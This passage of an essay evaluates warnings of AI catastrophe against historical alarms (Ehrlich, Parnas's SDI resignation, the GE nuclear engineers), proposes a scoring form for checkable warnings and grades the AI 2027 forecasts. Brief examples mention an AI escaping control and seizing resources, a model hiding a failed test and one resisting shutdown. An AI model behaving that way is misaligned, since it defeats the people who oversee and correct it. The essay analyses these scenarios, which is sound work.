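Critics of extinction warnings often cite Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968). He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade, notably in Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed far fewer people than that, and world food production grew faster than the population.

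Ehrlich does resemble these researchers. He was a scientist with a large audience who predicted disaster within about a decade and was sure that things had gone too far for ordinary remedies. But he was an expert on butterflies, and evidence against him was already coming in. India had a record wheat harvest the year his book appeared, thanks to new varieties from the agronomist Norman Borlaug and others. The equivalent for AI would be alignment methods that improve as fast as the models do, which senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't have.

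Ehrlich's case also complicates the demand for remedies. He offered plenty, and a false alarm with a detailed programme can do much more damage than a vague one. He argued for cutting off food aid to countries he thought beyond saving, and wanted the United States to back compulsory sterilisation of Indian men with three or more children. Between 1975 and 1977 the Indian government, which had its own reasons to fear population growth, sterilised millions of people, many of them under coercion.

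We can't estimate how often alarms are false from one famous false alarm. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) collect cases of the opposite error, in which people ignored or resisted warnings that turned out to be right. For example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain didn't ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

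In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that didn't exist. They judged only four to be false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccinations left several hundred people with a paralysing illness. The others were saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. Most of the remaining 84 were real risks, unsettled cases, alarms that had led to no regulation, or rules that had exchanged one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

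Four out of 88 does not mean that 95% of warnings are true, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had complained about, not a random sample. They also excluded alarms on which no government acted, which presumably include most false ones. Some of their unsettled cases may yet prove harmless. The *Late lessons* volumes are an even more selective sample, since their editors mostly looked for warnings that had come true.

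The cases also differ from AI in their evidence. Deane could point to sick workers, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. A closer parallel is the 1974 warning by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who worked out from laboratory chemistry that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica eleven years later. But the theory made predictions that other chemists could test in the meantime. No history of warnings could include a correct prediction of human extinction.

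Acting on a false alarm isn't always a mistake. If the threshold for a measure is 5%, and a government acts every time the risk is just above that, then about 19 times out of 20 the disaster would not have happened anyway. Each of those decisions will look foolish afterwards, even though the policy is sound. But people stop listening after repeated alarms, which the formula doesn't account for. That is a reason to prefer a cheap, easily reversed remedy when the evidence is thin.

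### Precaution has risks too

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments should act before they are certain. Under the version that most governments accepted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against it. Because the measures must be cost-effective, the threshold rule still applies, and this version rules out very little. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. Sanders's pause comes close to that, since development would stop until a regulator had rules for showing that it was safe.

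The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids the precautions. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which governments should give special weight to the worst outcome when nobody can assign probabilities.

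Amodei makes the same kind of objection to a pause. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would also die because of a pause, though nobody could identify them. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions, in favor of a slowdown, that it could allow more time to improve security around biology labs as well as to work on alignment.

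The rule can also be used when acting would itself lead to deaths. Suppose a one-year pause would delay treatments that would have saved a million people, and would remove 1% of the risk that all 8.2 billion people die. The pause would be expected to save more lives than it lost if the risk of extinction were above 1 million divided by 82 million, or about 1.2%. That threshold is below the 5% or more that many AI researchers give for extinction or something similarly severe, and above the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the pause removed only a tenth as much of the risk, the threshold would be 12%, and most of those researchers should oppose the pause.

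If the loss includes all future generations, the threshold falls almost to zero, and almost any measure that helps at all is worth taking. But this argument supports rival measures equally well. Coxon could use it to defend a ban and Amodei to defend staying ahead of China, and each would think the other's policy raised the risk. A legislator would still have to find out which of them was right.

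## What a checkable warning contains

Most of the checks so far require an assessor to work out what the researcher meant. The researcher could save the assessor much of that work by answering eight questions in the warning. All eight can be answered without leaking documents or revealing trade secrets.

### A form for writers and assessors

For each item, an assessor gives 2 points if other people could check the answer, 1 if the answer is vague or partial, and 0 if there is no answer. The maximum score is 16.

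| Item | What the writer states | What earns 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What will happen, and to how many people | Two readers would agree on whether it had happened |
| Date | When it will happen | A calendar date or a fixed number of years |
| Steps | How today's situation leads to the harm | A critic could dispute each step separately |
| Evidence | Whether each main claim is an observation, an extrapolation or an opinion | Readers can tell which is which, and where to look for the observations |
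| Earlier events | What should happen sooner if the warning is right | At least one event with a date and a public way to check it |
| Change of mind | What would make the writer less worried | A named observation, and how far the writer's estimate would move |
| Interests | Employer, shares, funding and ties to campaigns | A reporter would find nothing important to add |
| Action | Who should do what, and when they could stop | An aide could start drafting from it |

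The evidence labels follow Davila Montenegro, who asks whether an insider is reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or giving a personal judgment. "This model hid a failed test in March" is an observation. "At this rate, models will run month-long projects by 2028" is an extrapolation, and "I think such a model would resist being shut down" is an opinion. All three can be worth hearing, but only the observation could appear in a test log.

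The score measures how easily people can check a warning, not whether it is true. A prediction that an asteroid will destroy Paris next Tuesday could score 16 and still be false.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, needed software to track incoming missiles, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (New York Times, 1985) reported that the SDI office had asked nine scientists to advise it on computing, at $1,000 a day. One of them, David Parnas of the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned on 28 June 1985 and attached 17 pages of memorandums to his resignation.

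Parnas published his reasons as eight short essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Programmers would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would end too quickly for anyone to fix a bug. Engineers knew how to build software that survives the failure of some of its parts, but he had seen this work only under certain conditions, none of which SDI met: engineers could predict the likely failures, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could tolerate missing a deadline.

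Other computer scientists could check much of this in 1985. He wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive realistic testing, which a single counterexample would have refuted. He described his attempt to rebuild one Navy program using the best available methods, which the Navy had expected to take two to four years and which was still unfinished after eight. He wrote that he could not build the SDI system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

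He also disclosed that he had consulted on defence projects for years and had no general objection to weapons research, so critics could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist.

Some of his colleagues on the panel thought he had been too hasty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, because the panel's purpose was to solve such problems. The panel's official answer, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), concluded that the software was feasible but recommended a looser, decentralised design that would make the programming easier. The panel had therefore taken one of his technical objections seriously enough to argue for a different system, whereas a vaguer resignation letter would have left critics with only his temperament to argue about.

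The United States never built the shield and replaced the programme with a more modest one in 1993. No such system existed when Parnas's 20 years ended in 2005, so his forecast held. But it never got a full test, because the Cold War had ended and nobody was still trying to meet Reagan's goal. Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct than anyone could in 1985, so he was wise to set a time limit. His further claim that people would never be able to trust the system is harder to grade.

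### The General Electric engineers

In February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, resigned together. Minor's resignation letter, which a student newspaper printed under the title *Gregory Minor* (Minor, 1976), is about as sweeping as Coxon's thread. He wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered "all life on this planet" and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He also feared that the world would quickly use up its uranium and have to run on plutonium, a claim that could be checked and turned out to be wrong.

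Their testimony to Congress later that month was much more specific. Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* describes the hearing, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held under a chairman who had promoted nuclear power for two decades. Bridenbaugh had managed General Electric's review of the Mark I containment, the steel structure and pool of water meant to hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. The original designers had overlooked some of the forces that a sudden rush of steam would exert on it. Engineers could check this with calculations and scale tests.

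According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, General Electric officials responded by pointing out that hundreds of people in the industry believed reactors could run safely. This response did not address the fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the plants keep operating while their owners studied the problem, but by 1980 it had accepted that the forces were real and was requiring owners to strengthen the containments.

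Bridenbaugh was only partly right about the Mark I containment, although many reporters wrote that he had predicted the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors with Mark I containments melted down. His concern in 1976 was a sudden load from a broken pipe. At Fukushima, the tsunami cut off the power for cooling, and the containments leaked after long exposure to heat and pressure. The accident does support the wider worry that Mark I containments had too little margin.

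The three engineers also told the committee that so many defects made a serious accident certain, and only the time and place were unknown. Three years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. But the forecast gave no date or place, so no number of safe years could have proved it wrong. The claim about the containment was much more useful to the regulator because it identified a part that somebody could reinforce.

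The engineers had obvious interests, but these didn't affect how much pressure the steel could take. They planned to work full time for a California referendum against new reactors, and Time reported that a leader of the campaign had helped them stage their announcement. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one.

### Kokotajlo's dated forecasts

Kokotajlo published one scenario before he joined OpenAI and another after he left. He wrote the first, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. This is a friendly review, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the second scenario.

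*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 and ends up with superintelligence. People slow down in time in one ending, but in the other, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. The team gave numbers and dates wherever it could because it found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague".

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. The AI Futures Project added more results in August. The table shows some results from both.

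| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted improvement |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October |
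| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The gap was two months at most |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | There was no sign of it by August |

In February, the team concluded that the quantities it had forecast were changing about 65% as fast as predicted. It raised this to about 75% in July, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. Its biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, though it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

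The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The team got about 65% by averaging within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. Some wording was also too loose to grade. The team had predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. Then Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted this, and the team could not decide whether it counted.

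People who grade their own forecasts have an interest in the result, so praise from an outside skeptic is better evidence than praise from a co-author. In 2025, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied the team's models and predicted slower progress, found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, it described many of the scenario's specific predictions as "scarily close" to reality.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more critical. He compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that their AI systems complete 80% of the time, and found the scenario's figures more than 100 times too high. The team had found AI's progress on METR's coding tests roughly on schedule. Both findings can be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. But the scenario depends on AI systems doing real research,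 so Naam's comparison is more relevant, and the grades above are probably too high on this point.

#### How his dates have moved

The table gives the year by which Kokotajlo thought artificial general intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving. It comes mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The first two entries are rough conversions from other forecasts.

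| When he gave the estimate | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The April change, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came mainly from faster progress in coding. A much larger change followed on 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect AI systems to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which would put that speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

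Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The team volunteered this figure and admits it hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. The team does report evidence against itself, but its forecasts can change by a year or more after a single, partly redacted report.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the team changed its mind too quickly. He argues that METR's findings cover the automation of AI research, but not whether automated researchers could then master every other field. This point is strong, because people who expect superintelligence much later mostly doubt that step. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration.

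Revising a forecast is usually better than defending it, and readers can judge Kokotajlo's revisions only because he published the earlier dates. But the predictions graded so far concern progress, money and politics, so the grades are little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

### Four warnings on the form

Each mark below applies only to the original warning, not to later interviews or updates. Coxon's marks are based on his seven posts, and Robinson's are based on the claims from his essay that news outlets reported.

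| Item | Coxon | Robinson | Parnas | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2: everyone dies | 1: hospitals lose their systems, but he gives no scale | 2: the shield's software cannot meet Reagan's goal | 2: nearly everyone dies in one ending |
| Date | 1: "the end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030 | 0: none | 2: no solution within 20 years | 2: dates throughout |
| Steps | 1: self-improving AI gains power, but he doesn't explain the deaths | 2: labs release first and fix later, so failures recur and grow | 2: each feature of the system comes with its consequence | 2: a full story from 2025 to 2030 |
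| Evidence | 1: reports colleagues' beliefs, but gives nothing to support "irresponsible" | 1: describes a practice he saw, but treats his judgment of it as certain | 2: separates his experience from his expectations | 2: supplements explain the trends and guesses |
| Earlier events | 1: AI will "hack anything" soon, with no test | 1: bigger failures, with no measure | 1: only small gains from new methods, with no measure | 2: many, with numbers |
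| Change of mind | 0: nothing | 0: nothing | 1: asks for counterexamples on one point | 1: offers prizes for rival scenarios, but sets no test |
| Interests | 1: names his employers, but not his OpenAI shares | 1: gives his role, but not his finances | 2: describes his defence work | 1: gives the team's backgrounds, but little on what it might gain |
| Action | 1: a temporary ban, with no end | 1: backup safeguards, with no standard | 1: opposes funding the project for its research, with no condition for reconsidering | 0: explicitly recommends nothing |
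| Total | 8 | 7 | 13 | 12 |

Another assessor could easily score any of these two points higher or lower, so it doesn't matter which of Coxon and Robinson ranks higher. Coxon gets full marks for a clearly defined harm, yet a hospital regulator would learn more from Robinson. Readers should therefore look at the rows that matter to them before the total.

None of the four gets full marks for saying what would change the writer's mind. This is probably the hardest item, because someone who has just given up a job over a danger will find it uncomfortable to describe how they might be wrong. The weakness behind *AI 2027*'s lowest mark is easier to fix, and the team did so in 2026 by publishing a plan and proposals for American law.

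### Coxon's sentence as a checkable claim

The example below fills in the form by expanding Coxon's best-known sentence, which is about what the people building AI believe. The numbers and opinions are invented, and the wording is not Coxon's.

> I did pretraining research at OpenAI for nearly three years and at Anthropic for four months. I asked 20 colleagues, and 12 put the chance that AI kills virtually everyone by 31 December 2030 at 10% or more. An anonymous survey could check that observation. My own estimate of 15% is an opinion. I expect AI to take over AI research, become far more capable than people, pursue aims that nobody intended, escape our control and take the resources we need to live. If I am right, by the end of 2027 an AI system will probably have invented a training method that matches the best new human one in an independent test. If none has, I will lower my estimate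 to about 3%. I own shares in OpenAI. Congress should stop labs from training more capable models until outside testers have tried for a year to make the current ones attack real systems and failed.

This would fit in a thread of seven posts and reveals nothing about how any model works. The last step is still the weakest, because one clause about resources does not explain how everyone dies.

The 3% comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the writer thinks the invention is 90% likely by the end of 2027 if AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, and 50% likely if it isn't. If the invention doesn't arrive, the estimate becomes

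(0.15 × 0.1) / (0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 3.4%

If the invention does arrive, the estimate rises from 15% to only about 24%, because its arrival was fairly likely anyway. A writer who does this calculation in advance can't later treat the invention as proof or dismiss its absence.

Outsiders can also supply these details when the original speaker hasn't. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes Anthropic's loose forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, defines it precisely enough that it could be proved false, and describes what would have to happen first. It gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. An aide could do the same with a resignation warning, then ask the researcher whether the result is fair.

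### What specificity costs

A detailed prediction is less likely to come true than a broad one. If a scenario has ten details, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, acknowledged this in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), but thought working out a specific possibility was valuable even if it was unlikely. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

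Detail can also make a story seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union for any reason, and another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group gave a higher probability, even though a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A writer can avoid misleading people this way by giving a probability for the broad claim and offering the scenario as one example.

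Specific predictions are easier to mock, too. Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. They had compared his old *most likely* year for AGI with his new *median*, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. These can differ a lot. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years since publication. The newspapers were careless, but it was predictable that people would treat a year in the title as a deadline.

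A precise warning may also reach fewer people. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reports that about a million people visited the *AI 2027* page in its first few weeks. Coxon's thread had well over 100 times as many views in five days. The gap in attention is probably still large, though smaller than these figures suggest, because a view takes a second while reading the scenario takes an hour or more.

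Vague warnings can also lead to action. After Coxon's thread, Semafor reported growing agreement in the Senate on a bipartisan bill. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on legislation about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. But Coxon was mainly afraid of AI that improves itself. If his warning helped produce the bill, the senators seem to have decided for themselves which danger it should address.

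Parnas was brief and specific. Newspapers in North America and Europe covered his resignation, and anyone who doubted him could read his essays. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he was testifying to a congressional committee by December. Coxon could have kept his seven posts unchanged and added a link to two pages of answers.
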